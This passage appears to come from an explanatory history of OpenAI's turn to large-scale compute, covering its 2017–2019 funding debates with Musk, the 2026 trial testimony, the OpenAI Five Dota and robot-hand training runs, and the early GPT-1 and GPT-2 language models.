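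Brockman replied to Musk the same evening with a different view. Over the next three years, he wrote, OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data center and the best software team. He said it had "a credible path" on software through self-play among many agents, which he thought Dota and AlphaGo (DeepMind's program for the board game Go) had validated. He acknowledged "a small but finite number of limitations" in deep learning that still kept systems from learning as much as people do from the same amount of experience. So in early 2018 OpenAI's leaders planned to build enormous computers and use them on games.

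Language models first appear as a serious prospect in an update that Altman sent Musk on December 17, 2018, six months after GPT-1. He wrote that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language" and hoped to generate short stories and produce a good dialogue bot the following year. He also said it would consider its current approach to reinforcement learning complete after a final Dota tournament. A good part of the message was still about robot hands and agents playing laser tag.

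### From GPUs to billions of dollars

OpenAI's estimate of the money it needed grew quickly once Sutskever had made his case.

| Date | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | At most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run | 5,000 GPUs |
| August 2017 | More than $100 million | A data center alone |
| November 2017 | At most $150 million | OpenAI's needs for 2018 |
| January 2018 | $10 billion | The target of a proposed sale of a new cryptocurrency |
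| December 2018 | "Billions per year" | Musk's estimate of what competing with Google would take |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft's first investment |

The founders began to talk about changing the nonprofit almost immediately. On July 13, 2017, the day after Sutskever's long email, Brockman met Musk and then told Musk's aide Shivon Zilis that Musk had said to do what was needed about GPUs. The meeting had also turned from a possible merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, to how OpenAI should be structured. Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be right, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On August 11, the night OpenAI's Dota program won, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event". The $100 million data center appears in notes that Zilis sent Musk on August 28.

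The negotiations failed in September because Musk wanted control of the new company and the others refused. He suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla so that car sales could pay for the research, and Karpathy recommended the same in his January 2018 email. The founders considered raising the $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, but they and Musk lost interest in the idea. Musk left the board in February 2018.

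Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. The draft that Altman sent to Musk defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable creative work, and committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It did not mention compute by name, but said that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and would try to minimize conflicts of interest. Later that April, Zilis wrote in an update that Altman had told her the Dota program was improving so sharply that some staff worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

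When OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, it explained the change in terms of computing. According to the draft announcement, compute investments across the field had grown exponentially, OpenAI had needed to scale much faster than planned, and it expected to raise "many billions of dollars" in the coming years. OpenAI LP could give investors and employees a return, but the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Brockman became chairman and Altman chief executive.

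Musk had already told them, on December 26, 2018, that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." He said that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately "or forget it". His argument was that OpenAI had to match Google's budget to compete, which is different from believing that compute leads to AGI, but several of the emails about money mix the two beliefs.

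### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft provided the first billion dollars, for reasons that differed from OpenAI's. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had been skeptical. In an email on March 7, 2018, he wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, because he could not imagine that they had funded open research in order to create a closed business. OpenAI had recently moved its computing from Microsoft to Google, according to GeekWire, which covered his testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

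In June 2019 Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment in a confidential memo that became a trial exhibit. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own infrastructure for training AI, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to run its own program without delay and risk. It also needed a demanding customer, as Google had in its own laboratories, to show what it should build next for its cloud service, Azure.

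The deal between Microsoft and OpenAI followed in July 2019. GeekWire reports that within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Scott wanted to catch up with Google and improve a cloud business, so he would have had grounds to invest even if he thought AGI was a century away. The investment is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's leaders were committed to large-scale training, but not that they had convinced anyone else that scale leads to human-level AI.

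### The 2026 trial

The founders testified about these events in the spring of 2026, when Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland, California. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified on May 11 that beating an elite Dota player in August 2017 led to the "realization" that OpenAI would "need a big computer", one he compared to the human brain. The founders then began discussing "outlandish ideas" for getting it, including for-profit structures.

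His emails show a different order. He had asked for ten times as many GPUs in June and made the general argument about hardware in July. For-profit plans were also under way before the match, as his July 20 update listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks. The win probably made a belief he already held more urgent and gave the founders something to show investors. In sworn testimony nine years later, he remembered this gradual change as a single moment of discovery, which is a natural mistake.

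Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked Ilya Sutskever how more computing had improved OpenAI's systems. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he answered that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat". He also testified that OpenAI had reasonable success with donations but needed "a lot of dollars", and that becoming a for-profit was the consensus solution.

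Altman took the stand the next day. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he argued a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. A week earlier, Musk's lawyers had questioned Brockman about diary entries from 2017. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that one entry seemed to show him keen on "making money for us". By the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion. Reuters (2026) reports that Sutskever valued his own stake at about $7 billion.

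The trial settled none of this. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and they did not go on to consider his allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The dispute over timing also helps explain what OpenAI chose to publish. Its lawyers needed to show that Musk should have known about the for-profit plans years earlier, and emails from 2017 in which he discussed both compute and a new structure showed this.

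### Did the belief come from a need for money?

The trial raised a less flattering explanation of the founders' conviction. On this view, OpenAI's leaders were drawn to the idea that progress depends on compute because it justified a company that would make them rich, not because the evidence led them to it. A laboratory that holds this belief has to raise a lot of capital, which its founders can do only by offering a return, and they are likely to end up with shares themselves.

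The emails contain evidence that their writers' interests influenced their positions. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had "allowed the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" to drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to Musk's demand for control. Sutskever's two emails about compute were also requests to OpenAI's largest donor. Karpathy had an interest too, since he worked for Musk at Tesla and concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. Nobody who argued for the importance of compute in the correspondence recommended anything that would have reduced his own organization's money or influence.

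The order of events is some evidence that Sutskever wasn't using scale as an excuse to start a company. He set out his case for bigger experiments in June 2017 without mentioning a change of structure, and the for-profit idea first appears that summer on July 13. He also asked for only $12 million of GPUs, which a nonprofit with wealthy donors could afford, and Musk agreed straight away. Someone looking for an excuse would probably have asked for more than a donor could give.

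But a gap of one month is short, and the founders also talked in person and by phone. In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI says it realized in "early 2017" that it would need billions, yet the first email it cites in support is from June. The journalist Karen Hao reported in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (MIT Technology Review, February 2020) that in March 2017 Brockman and a few colleagues began drafting an internal plan for reaching AGI. They found that the compute behind the field's leading results was doubling every 3.4 months, and concluded that they could not keep up as a nonprofit. Hao published this four years before Musk sued, so the lawsuit cannot have influenced it, although Brockman was one of her sources and OpenAI LP already existed. If she was right, the belief in compute and the doubts about the nonprofit arose together, and the dates of the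 emails cannot show which caused which.

In her article, Hao also distinguished people who think AGI requires a new paradigm from people who think the necessary techniques already exist and only need to be scaled and combined. She placed OpenAI close to the second extreme, though Brockman and Sutskever denied that scaling was their only strategy. She described a team inside the company that measured how much existing algorithms would improve with more data and compute, and reported that its results had confirmed the leaders' instincts. That wording suggests the leaders' conviction came before the controlled experiments. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, she argued that building ever larger models was one choice among several and compared the companies that made that choice to colonial empires.

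Brockman's private journal is better evidence than the emails because he wasn't writing it to persuade a donor. Musk's lawyers obtained it during the case and quoted passages in which he worried about misleading Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts in response. On November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a public purpose. In notes on that day's discussion, Sutskever had described this as only a mild preference and said he could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

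Brockman would have been unlikely to write this in his own journal if he had invented the need for capital. The entry suggests that he and Sutskever believed the largest expenses would come later, as computers and experiments grew, and were not pretending to need the money already. However, OpenAI itself selected this excerpt, and Musk's lawyers used what Brockman wrote about money elsewhere in the journal against him.

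Financial interest also doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain from an OpenAI company came to similar views. Amodei measured the effect of data and model size at Baidu in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Sutskever had believed in large networks since his doctorate, and he had left a lucrative job at Google to join a nonprofit. Money better explains what happened to the belief next. The founders were presenting it to investors, which affected who heard about it. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had much more appetite for investing than for donating. A modest interest in bigger experiments became a plan to spend billions partly because investors were willing to fund it.

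After March 2019, OpenAI's employees could profit from its success, and the company had promised investors that it would scale up. The dates of later emails and funding rounds therefore cannot show whether its leaders believed in scaling independently of these incentives.

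## Game-playing and robotics runs, 2017 to 2019

When Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that progress came from big experiments, his main example was a program that was learning to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI worked on it until April 2019, when the program beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training in detail.

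In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The program chose an action several times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical game of chess and 150 in Go.

### How the program learned

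OpenAI trained its Dota program with reinforcement learning because nobody knows the correct move at a given moment in the game, which rules out supervised learning. A neural network received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game and gave a probability to each available action. The program drew an action at random according to those probabilities and received rewards for events such as collecting gold or winning. The training algorithm then had to determine which of thousands of earlier actions had earned a reward.

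OpenAI did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm its own researchers had published in 2017. Besides choosing actions, the network estimated how much reward it could expect from the current position. If an action led to more reward than the estimate, PPO made it more likely in similar positions, and if it led to less, PPO made it less likely. The difference between the result and the estimate is the advantage, A. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

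$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\text{new probability of the action}}{\text{probability when the program played it}}$$

The clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the program chose an action with a probability of 10%, and it turned out well. Raising that probability to 12% increases PPO's objective, but raising it further does not. The limit is there because the games were played by the old version of the network, so they are a poor guide to how a very different version would do.

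The network trained by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, which kept it from forgetting how to beat strategies it had abandoned. OpenAI (2018) reported in June that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, began to gather resources after several hours, and used basic human strategies after several days.

Thousands of machines ran this process in a continuous loop:

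1. Ordinary processors ran many games at once, at about half the normal speed.
2. One group of GPUs ran the network and chose the actions.
3. About once a minute, the game machines sent their latest stretch of play to a second group of GPUs.
4. Each GPU in the second group worked out how to change the weights, using 120 samples of 16 time steps each. The system averaged the proposed changes and applied the result to the network.
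5. After 32 such updates the system published the new weights, and the game machines began to play with them.

At its peak the second group had 1,536 GPUs, so each update used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 time steps, or about 109 hours of play. Batches this large help because luck affects each game so much that a bad action can precede a win, and only an average over many games shows that the action was bad.

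The large batches were not an efficient use of compute, at least early in training. In small experiments, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times larger made learning about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill took less time but roughly three times as much compute. An earlier OpenAI study of batch sizes had led them to hope for a speedup proportional to batch size. They suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, but they could not afford to test this.

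### From one player to five

OpenAI's first Dota program played a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side. In March 2017 it could beat other programs but played poorly against people. The team then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties during training, so the program had to handle unfamiliar situations, and it began to beat people. In August it beat leading professionals at The International, Dota's annual championship.

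The team was not sure the approach would extend to five heroes a side, according to Quartz. By June 2018 the five-hero system, OpenAI Five, was using 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores and playing the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day. It had beaten amateur players and won games against a semi-professional team. Against stronger opponents, Berner and colleagues list mixed results that summer and only wins afterward.

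| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Five strong players, four of them with professional experience | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese players, at The International | 0–2 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
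| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The loss on August 5 came after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the program, as OpenAI (2018) explained the next day.

After the April victory, OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International to eight times more training compute. The project was already using nearly all its compute to train one network, so the team could add more only by training for longer. The program's experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to about 45,000. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International, although the games used a newer release of Dota, which favored the April version.

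By the match against OG, the run had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take 50. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This includes only the GPUs that updated the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing the actions accounted for most of the rest. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reversals.

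This is good evidence that more compute improves results, the weakest of the four claims within the belief in scaling. It doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI changed other things too. On August 26, 2018, three days after the losses at The International, the team enlarged the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. Over the following months it gave the network more information about the game and control over more actions. Some of the eightfold increase in compute therefore went to the larger network rather than to more practice.

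The run gave much weaker support to the claim that improvement is predictable. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that it did not know whether it could beat top professionals that August, and it failed to. After the run, Berner and colleagues plotted the program's skill rating against compute, but the batch size, the network and the game had all changed during training. The rating began to climb faster at around 600 petaflop/s-days, and they thought a new game release and a newly available action had contributed. Nobody could have used such a curve in 2018 to calculate the compute needed to beat OG.

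### What the team had expected

Some of the best evidence for the common account, that laboratory experience produced the belief in scaling, is what OpenAI wrote about its own surprise. In the June 2018 announcement, the team wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that long games would require fundamentally new methods. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose broad goals and then works out the small steps toward each.

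Reinforcement learning programs usually give less weight to more distant rewards, partly because it is hard to trace a distant result back to one action. In the experiments that introduced PPO, a reward lost half its weight after at most half a second of delay. But a Dota player may give up gold now for control of the map many minutes later. OpenAI started with a half-life of 46 seconds and gradually raised it to five minutes, and PPO kept learning. The team concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when they run at sufficient scale and explore well.

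OpenAI repeated the point in April 2019, writing that it had expected to need sophisticated algorithms but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Brockman told Quartz that an AI will learn if it can explore and has enough time.

These statements are better evidence of a change of mind than the interviews of the 2020s, because the team made them during the project and admitted that its earlier expectation had been wrong. But both posts also advertised jobs at OpenAI, and a story of surprising success would help attract applicants. Probably not everyone was surprised, since Sutskever had predicted a year earlier that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger, though he may not have known that the existing algorithm would be enough.

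### What else the result needed

The OpenAI Five team trained its program with rewards for events during a game as well as for winning, and based them on its members' knowledge of Dota. Winning earned 5 points and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, while a hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong part of the map. A hero also lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned points, and without the penalty the total reward would have been too high. A setting called team spirit determined how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards, and the team raised it during training so that heroes learned to fight before they learned to cooperate.

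It is uncertain how much the table of hand-designed rewards mattered. When the team rewarded the one-hero program only for winning or losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level. A small run of the five-hero game with the same simple reward reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a program that followed hand-written rules and 254 for the version that beat OG. A gap of about 8 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The programs could therefore learn to play without hand-designed rewards, but nobody tried to reach champion level without them.

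Amodei later gave Patel a reason to prefer language models, and it applies to this work. He said reinforcement learning slows researchers down because they have to design the objective, while the objective of predicting the next word is already "there for you".

The rules also favored the program. It played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once, and the human teams played under the same limits. When OpenAI trained it on 25 heroes, it reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes in the time available. Hand-written rules bought its items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers equipment. The program received the state of the game as numbers, so it did not have to learn to read a screen.

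OpenAI also tested the program against the public over four days in April 2019, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Many human teams quit before the end, and OpenAI counted those games as wins, but the rate is still about 99% without them. Twenty-nine teams beat the program, winning 42 games in total. The program was hard to exploit within its restricted version of Dota, but the test could not show how it would have played the full game.

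The strongest evidence that ideas mattered as well as compute is a second training run, which the team called Rerun. During the first run, OpenAI changed the network or the game more than twenty times. To avoid starting over each time, it used a technique it called surgery, which transfers the trained weights into a modified network that plays as well as the old one. After the match against OG, the team trained a new network from scratch with the final design. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten the champions.

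Knowing the right design in advance was therefore worth about as much as a fivefold increase in compute. The comparison is rough because the first run used much of its compute on versions of the game and network that the team later replaced. Still, the team had learned the design by running large experiments, as Sutskever had argued researchers would. The same paper contains evidence that small technical choices mattered a great deal. Training on each piece of game data two or three times, instead of once as intended, halved the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues concluded that, early in training, high-quality data mattered even more than the amount of compute.

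These runs cannot show that compute matters more than ideas, because the team never held one fixed while increasing the other at full scale. The argument for compute is that PPO was an existing algorithm and the network was mostly a single LSTM, a design from the 1990s.

### A robot hand that learned in simulation

Berner and colleagues hypothesized only that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams that can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Most of what people do does not fit that description, but OpenAI had written in June 2018 that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its use on real-world tasks. At the time, its robotics team was already using the same training software and PPO on a robot hand.

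In October 2019, two years later than Sutskever had promised Musk, the hand solved a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained its controller entirely in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to rotate the top face and flip the cube to bring another face to the top.

A simulated hand differs from a real one in friction, weight and many other ways, and a network trained in only one simulation often fails on a real robot. The team therefore trained the network in many different simulations. Its algorithm, automatic domain randomization, began with a single simulation that matched measurements of the real robot. It then set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the network. It widened the range if the network did well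 and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, the simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, while real gravity is about 9.8.

The training used 64 GPUs and more than 29,000 processor cores, and the network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then tested each version ten times on the real hand, using the same scramble each time. The full scramble took 26 quarter turns to solve, the most any scramble can require, and the half scramble took 15.

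| Version of the controller | How it tracked the faces | Average moves completed, out of 50 | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, best version | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
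| Automatic ranges, best version | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each version had only ten trials, so these percentages are imprecise. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The improvement from two weeks to several months of training is much larger than the uncertainty in the average number of moves, so this is another case in which more training and compute produced a better system. As with Dota, the team also changed the network and the simulation along the way.

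Automatic randomization was also a new idea that helped without any extra compute. On the simpler task of turning a block to a chosen position, the team compared two controllers trained for the same time on the same hardware. On the real hand, the controller with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 turns in a row, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, about five times as many. The Dota project had no such comparison of methods at equal compute.

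The cube project also suggested that varied training data could produce an ability nobody had trained for directly. The network had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues expected that if the simulations were too varied to memorize, it would learn to infer the properties of the cube and hand it was using. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers wiped its memory, it slowed down and then recovered. This resembles few-shot learning in language models, which also adapt without any change to their weights. But the network adapted only to differences in how a cube and a hand behave, which is much narrower than learning new tasks.

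### Missing data or a counterexample

Amodei thought robotics lacked only data. He told Patel that researchers working on one problem look "vertically", asking how to solve it, and do not compare it with other fields. A shortage of robot data can then look like evidence that scaling does not work.

A sceptic can reply that the robot hand had 13,000 years of experience and still failed to finish a full scramble in eight trials out of ten, while a person learns to turn the faces of a cube in minutes. The sceptic may conclude that the learning method was missing something that more experience would not supply.

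Amodei's best answer is that the 13,000 years of experience were simulated. The team could not measure everything about a real cube, so it had to train the network to handle a huge range of possible cubes. Real experience would have been more useful, but the hand could collect it only in real time, and parts of the hand wore out. This explanation is reasonable and fits his view that the quality and breadth of data matter as well as the quantity. But the team's Rubik's cube work did not include a measure of data quality that could have been used to predict success.

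The two views make different predictions. If Amodei is right, a robot trained on a large and varied set of real experience should improve steadily as the dataset grows, without a new learning method. OpenAI did not test this between 2017 and 2019, so the cube results leave open whether existing methods would have reached human-level dexterity with more scale. They are even weaker evidence about human-level AI.

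OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research and moved the team to other work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the hand, announced this in 2021 and said that a lack of data had held robotics back while other fields had plenty. His explanation matches Amodei's. A sceptic would also have expected the project to end, but the disagreement made little difference to OpenAI's plans, because the laboratory could train language models on existing text whether robots needed more data or better ideas.

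## Language models from 2017 to 2019: the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2

Language models avoided two of the difficulties that OpenAI had met with Dota and the robot hand, because people had already written the training data and nobody had to design a reward. A language model learns by predicting each next word of a text. "The cat sat on the mat" provides five of these predictions. Unlike the photographs used to train AlexNet, the text doesn't need people to label it, because it already contains the answers.

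Some of the exercises are hard. Amodei told Patel that predicting well what follows "two plus two equals" requires arithmetic. In his other example, Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To continue the story, a model has to track Mary's false belief about where the object is. Psychologists use stories like this to test whether young children understand other people's beliefs. Amodei reasoned that a model can keep improving its predictions only by solving such problems.

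But a network can also predict "four" because it has seen that sentence thousands of times. Experiments are needed to find out whether prediction leads to general abilities, and at what size.

### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, which described a network trained to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of Amazon product reviews. They wanted to know whether this training would be useful for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Earlier attempts to learn from unlabeled text had done worse than supervised learning. They suspected that earlier researchers had used networks that were too small, and had trained them on novels but tested them on very different material.

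They therefore chose training text that resembled the test. It was 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes. The recurrent network had a single layer of 4,096 units and about as many parameters as there were reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs.

The researchers then stopped training the network and ran it on sentences from movie reviews. They trained a simple linear classifier on labeled examples, using the values of the network's 4,096 units as input. The classifier correctly labeled 91.8% of the sentences in a standard test, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The previous best, 90.2%, came from combining the predictions of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the new method needed only 232 labeled examples to match those 30 models, which had learned from 6,920.

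The classifier relied on surprisingly few of the units, and one contained nearly all the information about sentiment. On a separate collection of movie reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. When the researchers fixed it at a positive value, the network wrote favorable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote complaints. The network had learned this without sentiment labels. Radford and his co-authors thought the most likely reason was that a reviewer's opinion strongly affects which words come next, so tracking it lowers the loss.

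OpenAI wrote that the team was "very surprised" and suggested that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input, including the next frame of a video. The result partly addressed the problem of learning without labels, which Sutskever had listed among the missing ideas in 2016.

The paper also reported the method's limits. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labeled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.2%, slightly below a simple classifier based on short sequences of words. The network did badly at judging how similar two image captions were in meaning. Radford and colleagues called the Yelp result a "capacity ceiling" and partly attributed it to the training data, because product reviews do not discuss hospitality or atmosphere. They proposed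 a larger network, a better architecture and a wider mix of text, but they had trained only one network at full scale and could not say how much a larger one would help.

### GPT-1

OpenAI's next model, which became known as GPT-1, used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and was trained on different text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

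A recurrent network has to squeeze everything it will need later into one running memory. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and uses attention to combine them:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here v_j is a list of numbers computed from word j, and w_ij is the weight that word j receives when the network processes word i. The network calculates each weight by comparing the two words, and the weights for a given word i add up to one. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it", however many words lie between them. The network can also process all the positions at once during training, which suits GPUs.

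GPT-1 had 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and it processed up to 512 tokens at a time. It was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, about a billion words in total, in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. The team wanted long continuous passages so that the model could learn connections between distant parts of a text. A news collection of about the same size was available, but its sentences were in shuffled order.

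Training GPT-1 on books was a slightly odd choice, because Radford and Sutskever had written a year earlier that nobody should expect a network trained on romance and fantasy books to capture the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 scored 91.3% on the Stanford sentiment test, while a sparse version of the earlier byte-by-byte network had scored 93.2%, so training on books lowered GPT-1's score only slightly, if at all.

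After pre-training, the team fine-tuned GPT-1 for each task by continuing to train it on labeled examples. This required one small new output layer and usually three passes through the examples. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, they joined the two sentences with a separator symbol and trained the network to classify the pair. Most competing systems had architectures designed for a particular task. GPT-1 used nearly the same network for every task and set a new record on 9 of 12 datasets.

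| Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| Answer questions from school reading exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical (correlation × 100) | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Decide whether two sentences are paraphrases | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| Decide whether a claim follows from a news text | 61.7 | 56.0 |

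The scores are percentages or similar measures, and higher is better. The news task had only 2,490 labeled examples. The team thought that training on several tasks at once would improve the result on that task, but had not tried it.

To find out what had caused the gains, Radford and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method. GPT-1 averaged 74.7 across eight tasks, compared with 59.9 for the same network without pre-training and 69.1 for an LSTM with pre-training. Pre-training therefore added about 15 points. The transformer's 5.6-point advantage over the LSTM is harder to interpret because the transformer had twelve layers and the LSTM had one. The paper did not vary the size of the transformer, so it contained no evidence that a larger GPT would do better.

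### Why transfer mattered more than a record

Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 convinced him because it was "sort of halfway to everywhere". He said that different small adjustments to a good language model made it solve different kinds of problems.

GPT-1's gains on nine tests all came from pre-training. They were stronger evidence than a record on a single test, which a researcher can set with a design that suits only that test. Anything that improved pre-training would probably improve all nine results, and OpenAI already knew that it could add text and compute. Spending more on the Dota program, by contrast, only made it better at Dota.

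The model also showed some ability before fine-tuning. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, the team added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or to "negative". OpenAI reported that this method was right about 80% of the time. Scores on this test and three similar ones rose steadily during pre-training, which suggested that the model was learning the tasks by learning to predict text.

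Still, "everywhere" was too broad, because the twelve datasets only required the model to classify, compare or choose between texts, not to write any. Amodei said a little fine-tuning might add translation, but the GPT-1 paper did not test it.

The experiment also used little compute compared with OpenAI's other work. GPT-1 took about one petaflop/s-day, while updating the weights of OpenAI Five took about 770 in the run that beat the Dota 2 world champions. In its announcement, OpenAI listed GPT-1's compute requirements as a drawback because language researchers usually trained small models on a single GPU. But those requirements left a lot of room to scale up at a laboratory that was already running the Dota project.

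### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The design changed little, although the model could now process 1,024 tokens at once and the team moved some of the normalization steps.

The training text changed more. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted it to be as varied as possible. The largest existing collections of web pages contained a lot of unintelligible text, so the team collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a measure of other users' approval. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

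"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, gave a more formal version of the argument that learning to predict text leads to general ability. A translation exercise can be written as a sequence of an instruction, an English sentence and its French equivalent. A language model's loss on that sequence is the average of its losses on each token, and the losses on the French tokens are what a supervised translation system would minimize. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence would therefore also reach it on the translation. The web contains many natural examples of translation, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English.

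Radford and colleagues called the setting something of a toy and said the real problem was whether training could get near the minimum. In their early experiments, large language models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised learning. The argument also doesn't establish how large the model has to be. And the useful terms may be a tiny part of the loss, so a model can improve for a long time by getting better at something else. Amodei conceded this to Patel in 2023, saying that if scaling ever failed, his explanation would be that next-word prediction gave too much weight to the surface of a text and too little to the rare tokens that matter, for instance in programming.

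### Four sizes of one model

The team trained four models on WebText, the smallest of which was the same size as GPT-1, and tested them zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. Some of the tests only measured how well the models predicted text. LAMBADA, for example, asks a model to predict the last word of passages in which a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, accuracy | Missing nouns in children's books, accuracy | Wikipedia articles, perplexity |
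|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |
| Previous best, any system | 59.2% | 85.7% | 18.3 |

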